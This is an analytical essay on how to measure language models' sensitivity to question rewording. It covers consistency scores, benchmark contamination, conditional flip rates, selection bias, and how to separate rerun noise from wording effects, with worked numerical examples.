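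### What the consistency score counts

The 24 configurations are also a poor test of paraphrasing, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded only the instruction template, in two versions, and never the questions. The choice of template had no significant effect on average accuracy on any dataset, while the noise conditions had a small but significant effect on four of the six. Averages can hide changes that cancel out, so this doesn't prove that the template had no effect. The gap between the gpt-oss models shows that tied models can differ in stability, but not that they differ in robustness to paraphrase. It could come from stray characters, the number of examples or random sampling at the two temperatures.

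ToRR's robustness score depends only on how much a model's marks on a question vary, so consistently wrong answers count as robust, as they do in SCORE. On FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest robustness score of the 14 models, 0.63, and the lowest accuracy, 4%. The correlation between accuracy and robustness on FinQA is about −0.1 across all 14 models and about 0.6 without Llama 3.1 8B.

Lunardi and colleagues found a similar pattern among models of up to 15 billion parameters, where more accurate models tended to be less consistent (a correlation of −0.51). They suggest that weak models repeat the same answer because they understand little of the question. Six of the small models scored almost identically on every benchmark and averaged 24% on questions with four options, as we would expect if each always picked the same option number. Doing that would also make them perfectly consistent.

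Ashury-Tahan and colleagues addressed this problem by separately examining the questions that a model answered correctly in all configurations, and they found a similar pattern. This excludes wrong answers, but part of the remaining link between accuracy and robustness is arithmetic, because a model with low accuracy can't answer many questions correctly every time.

Their random baseline is also too easy to beat because it gives a model the same chance of success on every question, equal to its overall accuracy. At 94% accuracy, the chance of answering a question correctly all 24 times is 0.94²⁴, or about 23%, far below the observed consistency. But real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 99.5% chance of success on 90 questions and a 45% chance on the other 10, whatever the configuration. Its accuracy is also 94%, but it answers about 80% of the questions correctly all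 24 times. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore put a model far above the baseline.

### Memorised benchmark wording

Accuracy on the original benchmark wording can be misleading. Benchmark questions are on the public web, and developers train models on large amounts of web text, so a model may have already seen a question and its answer, which researchers call contamination. If the model remembers the answer only for the exact wording, any rewording can remove the advantage, and the drop in accuracy then measures exposure to the test rather than sensitivity to phrasing.

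For example, suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, each with four rewordings. Model E answers 70 questions correctly in every wording, and 10 more only in the benchmark wording, which it has memorised. Model F answers 80 questions correctly in the benchmark wording, but on 40 of them it gets one of the four rewordings wrong. Both models miss every wording of the remaining 20 questions.

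| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on rewordings | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Questions right in all four rewordings | 70% | 40% |
| Questions with mixed results across rewordings | 0% | 40% |

Models E and F each lose 10 points, E because it was trained on part of the test and F because its answers depend on phrasing. The accuracy drop can't distinguish these two causes.

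Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing older and newer benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings and counted the models whose headline score was higher than at least three quarters of their scores on those mixtures. If models had memorised older benchmarks more thoroughly, the counts should be higher for those benchmarks. The correlation between release date and the count was −0.33, which is in the expected direction but not significant. With only six benchmarks, it would have to be stronger than about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

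The comparison was also a weak test for memorisation, because all six benchmarks came out between 2017 and 2020, years before most of the models, and every model could have seen all of them. On MMLU, the newest, 28 of the 34 models still did better on the benchmark wording than on the mixtures. The result leaves open whether the models had memorised the benchmarks.

Smaller studies also leave open whether robustness simply follows accuracy. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost between 6 and 10 points on reworded school science questions. Navarro Carranza did not check the training data and leaves the cause of the drops open. Each model answered questions reworded by the other, so their drops can't be compared fairly.

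Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to connect accuracy losses after paraphrasing to web exposure. They tested six models on 100 MMLU questions, and the change in accuracy after paraphrasing ranged from a gain of 8.9 points for GPT-4o to a loss of 13.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. In a harder version that described key terms indirectly, the losses were largest in law and ethics, which the paper links to how often related questions appeared online. This is weak evidence about the cause of the losses, because there were only about 17 questions per subject and describing a term indirectly can add a reasoning step. DeepSeek-R1 also scored just 29% on the original questions, which suggests a fault in the test.

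Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because models often fail the benchmark wording and then answer a rewording correctly. This is a good point about the gains, but memorisation could still cause some of the losses. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of all 13 models across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than their accuracy on the benchmark wording. On TruthfulQA, some models lost accuracy and others gained. Memorised wording would explain the consistent drop on GSM8K, but so would faulty paraphrases.

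Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider contamination unlikely to explain their results, partly because no configuration stood out as especially favourable. However, all 24 configurations kept the question's original wording, so a model that had memorised a question could do better on it in every one. This would raise accuracy and consistency together and strengthen the correlation they found.

### Comparing rewordings with one another

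One remedy is to leave out the benchmark wording and compare the models only on rewordings. A model that has memorised only the published text has no advantage on these. In the example above, Model E gives the same result on all four rewordings of every question, while Model F gives mixed results on 40 questions. The evaluator should also check that the two models have similar accuracy on the rewordings, because memorisation may have created the tie in their headline scores.

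Rewording questions fails as a remedy to the extent that a model's memory of the originals carries over to other wordings. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on the questions of five benchmarks and measured how many questions kept the same grade, right or wrong, afterward. On GSM8K, with the milder form of training, the share was 74.8% for the original questions, 75.0% with altered syntax and 74.8% with synonyms, so light rewording gave almost no protection. On RepliQA, which contains questions about fictional people and places, altered syntax helped somewhat, raising the share from 70.9% to 77.6%.

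The training data may also contain reworded test questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on such questions matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval.

Such material also occurs without anyone planting it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched published training data for the model Olmo 3. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, they found at least one training item with equivalent content in different words. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they confirmed for MBPP and a second programming benchmark.

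A model trained on many versions of a question may answer every rewording correctly and appear robust. Comparing rewordings removes the advantage of having memorised one wording, but it can't show whether the model would be equally stable on a question that was not in its training data.

### Using unpublished questions

The evaluator needs new questions, which no model has seen, to rule out memorisation as the cause of a difference between wordings. The author of each question can write several wordings and choose one at random as the benchmark wording. The two models must also be tied on the new questions, since a tie on a public benchmark may not carry over.

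An evaluator can also estimate the effect of exposure by running the same procedure on public and new questions. If a model loses 8 points after rewording on the public set and 3 on the new set, memorised wording may account for about 5 of the 8 points. This works only if the two sets are similar in subject and difficulty and are reworded equally well.

The main obstacle is cost. Sun and colleagues note that GPQA's 448 expert-written questions cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. Questions about invented people and events, as in RepliQA, can also keep the answers out of the training data, but they test reading more than knowledge.

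Writing new questions in a familiar style doesn't fully remove the effect of earlier training either. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half. When such material made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data, the gain on unseen problems was still 10 to 11 points. New questions that copy a public benchmark's format may therefore favour the model with more practice in that format, even though neither model has seen the questions.

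## Comparing models only on questions they all answer correctly

Thomas and Thomas compare models only on questions that all of them answer correctly in the benchmark wording, so that no model looks more robust just because the questions it got right were easier.

The main dataset contains 50 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics verified by the proof-checking program Lean. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in about six ways, for example by reversing an inequality or replacing a term with its definition. Nine models then classified the 366 resulting statements as TRUE or FALSE. The correct answer is always TRUE. In one failure, GPT-4o answered TRUE to the statement that every natural number divides zero, but FALSE to the statement that zero has every natural number as a divisor.

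### Small gaps in accuracy become large gaps in the all-correct share

Errors compound in the all-correct share. If a model answered each wording correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its all-correct share over *k* wordings would be *p*^*k*. With six wordings, 95% accuracy would give an all-correct share of 0.95⁶ = 73.5%, and 90% accuracy would give 0.90⁶ = 53.1%, so a 5-point gap in accuracy would become a 20.4-point gap in the all-correct share.

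Accuracy over all wordings ranged from 86.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.4% for DeepSeek V3, and their all-correct shares were 50% and 82%. In an earlier abstract, Thomas and Thomas called this 32-point gap invisible to standard benchmarks. But for six wordings the formula gives 40% and 80%, so we would expect an even larger gap from the difference in accuracy alone.

In the current version, Thomas and Thomas conclude from a permutation test that most of the gap is mechanical. They randomly shuffled each model's right-or-wrong marks among all the statements and recomputed the all-correct share, repeating this 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps the number of errors the same but breaks up any tendency for errors to fall on the same theorem. The shuffled marks gave a spread of 40.3 points across the models, compared with 32.0 in the real data.

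The real spread is smaller because a model's errors cluster on the same theorems. Haiku gave about 51 wrong answers, but on only 25 theorems. Errors scattered at random would have affected at least 30. On average, the share of theorems a model got entirely right was about 9 points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data. The difference was significant at the 1% level for six of the eight models tested.

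Shuffling marks across theorems treats all theorems as equally hard, as the random baseline of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore explain this clustering, so it doesn't show that robustness is a separate trait.

### Two flips against eighteen

Thomas and Thomas therefore use the conditional flip rate, computed on the questions both models answer correctly. Using the same questions for both models adds new information, because a rate computed on each model's own correct answers would rank two models with equal headline scores the same way the all-correct share does.

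All the models answered the same 43 of the 50 theorems correctly in the benchmark wording. DeepSeek V3 failed at least one rewording of 2 of these (4.7%), and Haiku failed at least one rewording of 18 (41.9%). The paper doesn't give the overlap between the two lists. Even if there was none, two equally robust models would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 only about once in 2,500 times. The difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs of nine models.

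Thomas and Thomas give a 95% interval of 27% to 54% for Haiku, which appears to come from the 48 theorems that Haiku itself answered correctly. A proportion of 18 out of 43 has an interval of about 28% to 57%, and 2 out of 43 has an interval of about 1% to 15%.

The paper also reports that Haiku flips about nine times as often as DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 flipped only twice, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 36. The flip rate also excludes rewordings that the paper's audit flagged as faulty. With those included, DeepSeek V3 failed at least one wording of nine theorems, and the ratio would be closer to three.

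The objection about compounding still applies to the flip rate. Thomas and Thomas argue that it can't, because every model is already right on these 43 theorems, but that is true only of the benchmark wording. Accuracy over all wordings ranged from 87% to 97%, and the flip rate widens this 10-point range to 37 points because one failure is enough to count a theorem as flipped. The experiment does isolate a difference caused by the rewordings, but the apparent size of that difference depends on how many rewordings there are, so an evaluator should report accuracy on the rewordings alongside the flip rate.

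As a replication, Thomas and Thomas repeated the test on 103 theorems, which they call an independent set although it includes the original 50. All the models answered 84 of the 103 correctly in the benchmark wording. Of those 84, DeepSeek V3 flipped on 8 (9.5%) and Haiku on 35 (41.7%). If the 84 include the first 43 theorems, then DeepSeek V3 flipped on 6 of the 41 new ones (15%) and Haiku on 17 (41%). The new theorems support the direction of the result, but Haiku flipped on them only about three times as often as DeepSeek V3.

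It is also unclear how closely the flip rate follows general ability. In a workshop abstract, Thomas and Thomas call it "largely orthogonal to accuracy", whereas the current paper says it "still tracks capability". Both cite a rank correlation of −0.57 between accuracy in the benchmark wording and the flip rate. With nine models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.7 to be significant, so the data can't settle the question.

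### Eight answers to each statement

A single answer can't show whether a flip comes from the wording or from random variation between runs, so Thomas and Thomas collected eight answers to each statement at a temperature of 0.7. They called a flip systematic if at most a quarter of a model's answers to a rewording were correct. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 have no usable temperature setting, so their figures come from one answer per statement.

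| Model | Accuracy, all wordings | All-correct share | Flips ÷ theorems right in the benchmark wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | 2/50 |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 5/50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 80% | 4/49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 78% | 5/47 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% | 4/47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% | 5/47 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 78% | 9/49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 66% | not reported |
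| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | 17/48 |

The paper reports flips as percentages, and the counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages and their intervals. Each model's flips are measured on all the theorems it got right, not just the shared 43.

Haiku had 17 systematic flips and Sonnet had 5. Each model had only one flip that varied from answer to answer, so rerun noise explains very little of Haiku's high rate. Haiku's interval (22.9% to 50.0%) doesn't overlap with Sonnet's (2.1% to 19.1%).

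DeepSeek R1's interval (8.2% to 30.6%) overlaps Haiku's, although Thomas and Thomas say that Haiku's is separate from every other model's. Two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap, and on these counts the difference between Haiku and DeepSeek R1 is borderline.

### Models that tend to answer TRUE

On this dataset, a program that always replied TRUE would have an all-correct share of 100% and a flip rate of zero. A model with a mild tendency to answer TRUE will also look more robust than it is, and one that answers FALSE whenever it is unsure will look less robust.

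To check whether models simply favoured answering TRUE, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each theorem by making one small change, such as dropping a condition, and then reworded the false versions too. They ran this test on Sonnet and Haiku. With true and false statements given equal weight, Sonnet was right 93.2% of the time and Haiku 89.3%, so neither simply favoured TRUE.

| Conditional flip rate | Sonnet | Haiku |
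|---|---|---|
| True theorems | 12.8% | 39.6% |
| False versions | 6.7% | 14.6% |

The gap between the two models is 27 points on true theorems but only 8 on false ones. With fewer than 50 statements per model, a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance. Haiku may tend to answer FALSE when a statement is phrased in an unfamiliar way, which could explain the asymmetry. That would still be sensitivity to wording, but a narrower sensitivity than the flip rate on true theorems suggests.

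A larger problem is that this test left out DeepSeek V3, whose low flip rate could be explained by a tendency to answer TRUE. An earlier pilot gave DeepSeek V3 and Haiku five false statements in five wordings each. DeepSeek V3 called 8 of the 25 items true, and Haiku called 2 true. Five statements are too few for a conclusion, but the result suggests a bias that would make DeepSeek V3 look more robust than it is. Evaluators who use true-or-false questions should include equal numbers of true and false statements and report the flip rate for each separately.

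### Were these models tied?

DeepSeek V3 was clearly more accurate than Haiku over all wordings, at 96.4% against 86.0%. These figures aren't scores on the benchmark wording alone, since no whole number of theorems out of 50 gives 96.4%. Judging by the counts in the table, DeepSeek V3 answered all 50 theorems correctly in the benchmark wording and Haiku answered 48. On the rewordings alone, including the faulty ones, their accuracies were roughly 96% and 84%.

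This makes the pair more relevant to tied models than it appears from the published accuracies, because the gap between the two models grew from 4 points on the benchmark wording to about 12 on the rewordings. However, both headline scores are close to the maximum. Fifty theorems that almost every model gets right are too easy to show whether two models are equally able. Harder theorems might have separated these two even in the benchmark wording.

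DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini both scored 96.4% over all wordings and 50 out of 50 in the benchmark wording. Their all-correct shares of 82% and 80% differ by one theorem and their flips by three, and neither difference is close to significant. Thomas and Thomas decline to rank the models with flip rates between 8% and 18%, and a paired comparison of GPT-4o and Sonnet gave a p-value of about 0.85. They estimate that a test with 50 theorems can detect gaps in the all-correct share of about 24 points or more, so smaller differences may well exist.

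The July study by Faghih and colleagues tests tied models on many more questions. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 20B all scored 94.0% on about 970 GSM8K questions, and their conditional flip rates were 25.9%, 27.0% and 28.4%. These differences could be due to chance. The paper's main results show less inconsistency on GSM8K, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o is just as small in those results.

On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 changed 35 of its 109 correct answers (32%) when the questions were paraphrased, and the 8-billion-parameter version changed 11 of 116 (9%), although their benchmark scores were nearly equal. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from differences in difficulty, because each rate is based on a different set of questions.

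### Successes that were partly luck

Thomas and Thomas describe the theorems that a model answers correctly in the benchmark wording as ones it demonstrably knows. One correct answer to a true-or-false question is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a guess is right half the time. If the model also guesses on six rewordings, it has a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong, so nearly every lucky guess is later counted as a flip.

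Haiku flipped on 19 theorems in the single-answer analysis, and pure guessing can't explain most of those flips. Haiku missed two theorems in the benchmark wording. If those were failed guesses, we would expect about two of its correct answers to be successful guesses.

Intermediate cases are probably more common. A model may have a 70% chance of success on a randomly chosen wording and happen to succeed on the one in the benchmark. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how narrow such successes were. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of 500 MMLU questions correctly, and the paper tested six altered versions of each, some of which added distracting text. It also calculated the margin on every original question, which is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the strongest wrong one. Narrow successes were much more likely to become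 failures. If we pick one altered version that failed and one that didn't, the failed one had the smaller original margin about 87% of the time.

Psychologists know this problem as regression to the mean. *Regressive research*, a paper on unconscious mental processes, examines studies that select participants who score low on an awareness test and treat them as unaware. Some of them scored low by bad luck, so their true awareness is on average higher than their scores indicate. *Regressive research* calls this a "statistical inevitability" whenever the test contains measurement error. Similarly, if we choose questions because a model answered one wording correctly, the model will on average do worse on other wordings.

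Giving both models the same questions doesn't solve this, because each model can have a different number of lucky successes among them. A similar problem arose with ImageNet-v2, a new test set for image recognition. Its images were matched to the old ones on how often people agreed with an image's label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) shows that this matching introduced a bias, because the agreement rate for each image was only an estimate. Choosing questions that both models answer correctly in the benchmark wording also matches the models on a noisy measurement, and this one is very noisy because it consists of a single answer.

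Keeping only the questions a model originally answered correctly also hides wrong answers that become right after rephrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored a small model on science questions using several phrasings of each answer option. Compared with the original scoring, 149 right answers became wrong and 102 wrong answers became right. The paper attributes some of the newly wrong answers to an original phrasing that had favoured the correct option. A conditional flip rate would count only the 149 answers that became wrong.

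### Choosing questions with some wordings and counting flips on others

One remedy is to require more than one correct answer before including a question in the comparison. The evaluator divides each question's wordings into a selection set and a test set, keeps the questions that both models answer correctly in every selection wording, and counts flips only on the test wordings. If the selection set contains the benchmark wording and two rewordings, a model that gets a question right half the time has a 12.5% chance of answering all three correctly, compared with 50% for the benchmark wording alone. This selection also usually removes questions that a model answers correctly only because it memorised the benchmark wording.

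Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model X has a 98% chance of correctly answering any wording of 80 questions and no chance on the other 20. Model Y has a 98% chance on 60 questions and a 50% chance on the other 40. Their expected headline scores are almost the same, 78.4% and 78.8%. The table shows each model's expected flip rate over four test wordings, calculated on the questions that model answered correctly and assuming its answers are independent.

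| Selection wordings | Questions kept, X | Questions kept, Y | Flip rate, X | Flip rate, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 79 | 8% | 30% |
| 3 | 75 | 61 | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 72 | 55 | 8% | 10% |

Model Y seems far less robust when questions are selected using one wording. With five wordings, the models are nearly equal, because each model reliably answers most of the remaining questions. The one-wording comparison is the relevant one for a user who wants to know whether a correct benchmark answer will stay correct when the question is reworded. Using five wordings tests whether the models are equally stable on questions they answer reliably. An evaluator who reports only the 30% and 8% could easily give the impression that Model Y often fails on rewordings of questions it reliably gets right, when most of its flips occur on questions it answered correctly by luck.

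The wordings used to select questions must be separate from the wordings used to count flips. Thomas and Thomas keep them separate by selecting with the benchmark wording and counting flips on the rewordings. If an evaluator instead kept the questions with at least five right answers out of seven and counted flips on the same seven wordings, no question could show more than two failures, regardless of the model. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this as circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to select cases and to test them.

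The assignment of rewordings to sets is arbitrary, so the evaluator can repeat it at random many times and average the results. To compute an interval for the average, the evaluator should resample whole questions and repeat the entire procedure, including the selection, on each resample. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated splits for the related problem of picking the best of several systems and then estimating its quality. In its simulations, the intervals were too narrow when the two best systems were close in quality. An evaluator who uses the results to decide which near-tied pair of models to report could also get intervals that are too narrow.

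Another check is to compare every wording with every other, rather than only comparing paraphrases with the benchmark wording. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, did this on 500 questions. The share of wording pairs with contradictory answers correlated at 0.94 with the ordinary flip rate, and both measures ranked the models in the same order. This suggests that the choice of reference wording made little difference in this study. However, the study counted changed answers whether or not they were correct, so it doesn't show how much lucky successes matter.

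Stricter selection leaves fewer questions to compare. If two models each answer 70% of a benchmark correctly, between 40% and 70% of the questions are answered correctly by both, and requiring correct answers on additional wordings removes more. Requiring success only from the two models being compared keeps more questions than requiring it from every model in a panel, as was done for the 43 shared theorems. The remaining questions are also easier than the benchmark as a whole, and a difference in robustness may be largest on the harder questions that were removed. The evaluator should therefore report how many questions were left out and give the all-correct share on the full set alongside the flip rate on the selected set.

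## Separating rewording from rerunning

Many models answer differently when given the same input twice, so some of the changes an evaluator counts after rewording would have happened without it. This rerun noise inflates flip rates, possibly more for one model than for the other.

### Why identical inputs get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(score ÷ *T*), where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. One different token early in a calculation can lead to a different final answer.

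Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same input often gives different answers. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the evaluator can't see. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digits can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close.

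The effect is irregular. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to Qwen3-8B produced the same text alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the text differed from the 58th token. In a larger test by Thinking Machines Lab, described in *The Unseen Variable*, 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Most such differences probably don't change the final answer, but some do. Fixing the random seed doesn't reliably prevent them, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, and greedy decoding makes no random choice (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

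An evaluator who runs open-weight models on their own hardware can remove most of this noise. SGLang, a program for running models, has a deterministic mode that slows it down by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). With commercial models, the evaluator may not be able to set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, and *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message saying that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default of 1. If one of the two models runs at temperature zero and the other can't, their raw flip rates aren't comparable.

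### Measures that are above zero without any effect

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, regardless of its wording. The common measures would still give the following values.

| Measure | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 0 points |
| Two answers to one question differ in correctness | 18% |
| Conditional flip rate with four rewordings | 34% |
| Average absolute change per question, 20 answers before and 20 after | 7 points |
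| Average drop in the worst tenth of questions, same 20 and 20 | 17 points |

The accuracy drop is zero on average because random gains and losses cancel out. They don't cancel in the other measures, because a flip rate counts every change, an absolute value counts a random gain the same as a random loss, and the worst tenth consists of the questions with the unluckiest results.

For the same reason, rerun noise lowers the all-correct share. As calculated earlier, such a model gets all five wordings right 59% of the time, and it would get five identical requests right just as often. A low all-correct share is therefore evidence of sensitivity to wording only if it is lower than the share of questions the model gets right every time when the same wording is repeated that many times.

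### Seven wordings with five samples each

Faghih and colleagues ran a smaller experiment within their October 2026 study to separate the effect of rewording a question from that of rerunning it. Four models (GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B) answered 150 SimpleQA, 102 TruthfulQA and 150 GSM8K questions. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at temperature 0.7. The team then compared how often two answers to a question differed in correctness when they came from the same wording and from different wordings.

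In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often between different wordings than between runs of the same wording, with a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got about 1% of questions right, leaving few correct answers for rewording to change. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of pairs from the same wording and 17.2% of pairs from different wordings, so more than a third of the raw disagreement would have occurred without any rewording.

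The remaining 10.6 points have a simple interpretation. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of success on one wording of a question and *q* on another. Answers to the two wordings disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), which averages to *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting gives

(*p* − *q*)².

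So the excess is the average squared difference between the chances of success on two wordings. For Qwen-3 8B it would be 10.6 points if every pair of wordings differed by about 33 points, or if about one pair in nine had one wording that always succeeded and one that always failed, and the other pairs didn't differ. We can't distinguish these cases from the average alone, although the second is much worse for a user who happens to choose the wrong wording.

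Sending five different wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Benchmarks that measure reliability by repeating one prompt will therefore usually overstate a model's reliability for people who phrase things differently.

The study's main experiments used greedy decoding, so the team also measured rerun noise under that setting. Repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. This comparison is rougher because the repeats came from three models and a separate sample of 200 questions per benchmark, and a limit on answer length may have exaggerated the noise on GSM8K.

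Even a small amount of noise per answer adds up over several wordings. In the GSM8K rerun, 2.2% of Qwen-3 8B's outcomes changed, which changed the estimated accessibility of 11.6% of the questions. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 1.2% and 5.5%. The changes went up and down about equally often, so they would mostly cancel out in a comparison of averages. But Qwen-3 8B had about twice as much rerun noise as GPT-4.1-Mini, which would account for part of any gap between their all-correct shares.

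The sub-study establishes that wording matters for these four models. It doesn't test whether wording matters more for one than for another.

### Meaningless text before the question

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) compares models after correcting for rerun noise. It places long strings of invented words, made of random letters, before benchmark questions and leaves the questions unchanged. The results therefore don't directly measure the effect of rewording, but the method is useful for handling measures that noise pushes above zero.

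Each model answered up to 500 questions per benchmark at temperature 1. It answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of ten different texts, so there were 20 answers in each condition. A question's change is its success rate with added text minus its success rate without. If a model is right 14 times out of 20 without the text and 9 times with it, the change is −25 points. Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

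- Instability is the average size of the change over all questions, ignoring its direction.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops, or 50 questions out of 500.

Both would be above zero even if the text had no effect. The researchers estimated how far above zero with a bootstrap, which creates artificial experiments by redrawing from the real data:

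1. For each question, take only the 20 right-or-wrong marks from the runs without added text.
2. Draw 20 marks at random from these, with replacement, and treat them as the answers without text.
3. From the same 20 marks, draw ten groups of two and treat them as the answers with the ten texts.
4. Compute each question's change and then the two measures, exactly as in the real experiment.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results.

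Every mark in an artificial experiment comes from the same condition, so any change is due to chance. The averages are the noise floors, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted them from the observed values. On MMLU-Pro, two OpenAI models that were nearly tied gave these results without extended reasoning:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without added text | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Average change | +0.3 points | −2.1 points |
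| Instability, observed | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Noise floor | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Instability, corrected | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Worst-tail degradation, observed | 20.6 | 36.8 |
| Noise floor | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Worst-tail degradation, corrected | 10.0 | 26.2 |

About half of GPT-5.5's apparent worst-tail degradation was noise. The two models have equal noise floors, so correcting for noise leaves the gap between them at 16.2 points, but it raises the ratio of GPT-5.4's degradation to GPT-5.5's from 1.8 to 2.6.

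Correcting for noise can reverse a ranking when the models' noise floors differ. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an observed worst-tail degradation of 29.9 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 25.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers varied more from run to run, with a noise floor of 14.0 points compared with 8.2 for Gemini. Subtracting the noise floors leaves 15.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17.6 for Gemini.

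Subtracting the floor probably removes too much. The floor is the noise we would see if the text affected no question. If the text does hurt some questions badly, those questions fill much of the worst tenth, and luck has less effect on which questions land there. Zhang and colleagues therefore also split each question's answers into two halves, used one half to pick the worst tenth and measured the drop on the other. The drop was 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 5.8 to 18.4) and 29.0 for GPT-5.4 (19.9 to 38.1), both higher than subtracting the floor gives. It was 20.6 points for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the reversal between them shouldn't be taken as a real difference.

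The same reuse of data can create a false pattern. GPT-5.4's largest changes seemed to occur on questions where its uncertainty was already high, and the correlation between uncertainty and change was 0.66 on a log-odds scale. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers measured the two on separate answers.

By the split-sample intervals, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is about 3.0 standard errors. That would be strong evidence for a pair chosen in advance, but it falls just short of the roughly 3.1 required by a Bonferroni correction for the 28 possible pairs among the eight models. The result also depends on the setting and the benchmark. With low reasoning enabled, GPT-5.4 nearly caught up with GPT-5.5. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.5 had the larger worst-tail degradation, 11.0 points against 7.4, though the two models were far from tied there and the gap could be noise.

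### Repeating every question unchanged

A comparison of two models on rewordings doesn't need 20 answers per condition to control for rerun noise. The minimum is to send each question to each model a second time, unchanged. The evaluator then computes

excess change = change rate under rewording − change rate under repetition.

For example, two models might each answer 200 questions in the benchmark wording, in one rewording and in the benchmark wording again.

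| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change after rewording | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Answers that change on an unchanged repeat | 6 of 200 (3%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Excess change | 12 points | 3 points |

The raw flip rates are equal, but most of Model G's changes come from the rewording, while most of Model H's would have happened if the original wording had simply been rerun. A user of Model H still gets unstable answers, but choosing words more carefully wouldn't help much.

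Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, used this control on 60 public reasoning questions and 41 model versions. For each question, they sent the original, a version with relabelled answer options, a version with the options reordered, and a byte-identical repeat of the original. They then subtracted the rate at which answers changed on the repeat from the rates for relabelling and reordering, using only questions for which all the relevant answers were available. Relabelling and reordering aren't rewording, but the control works the same way.

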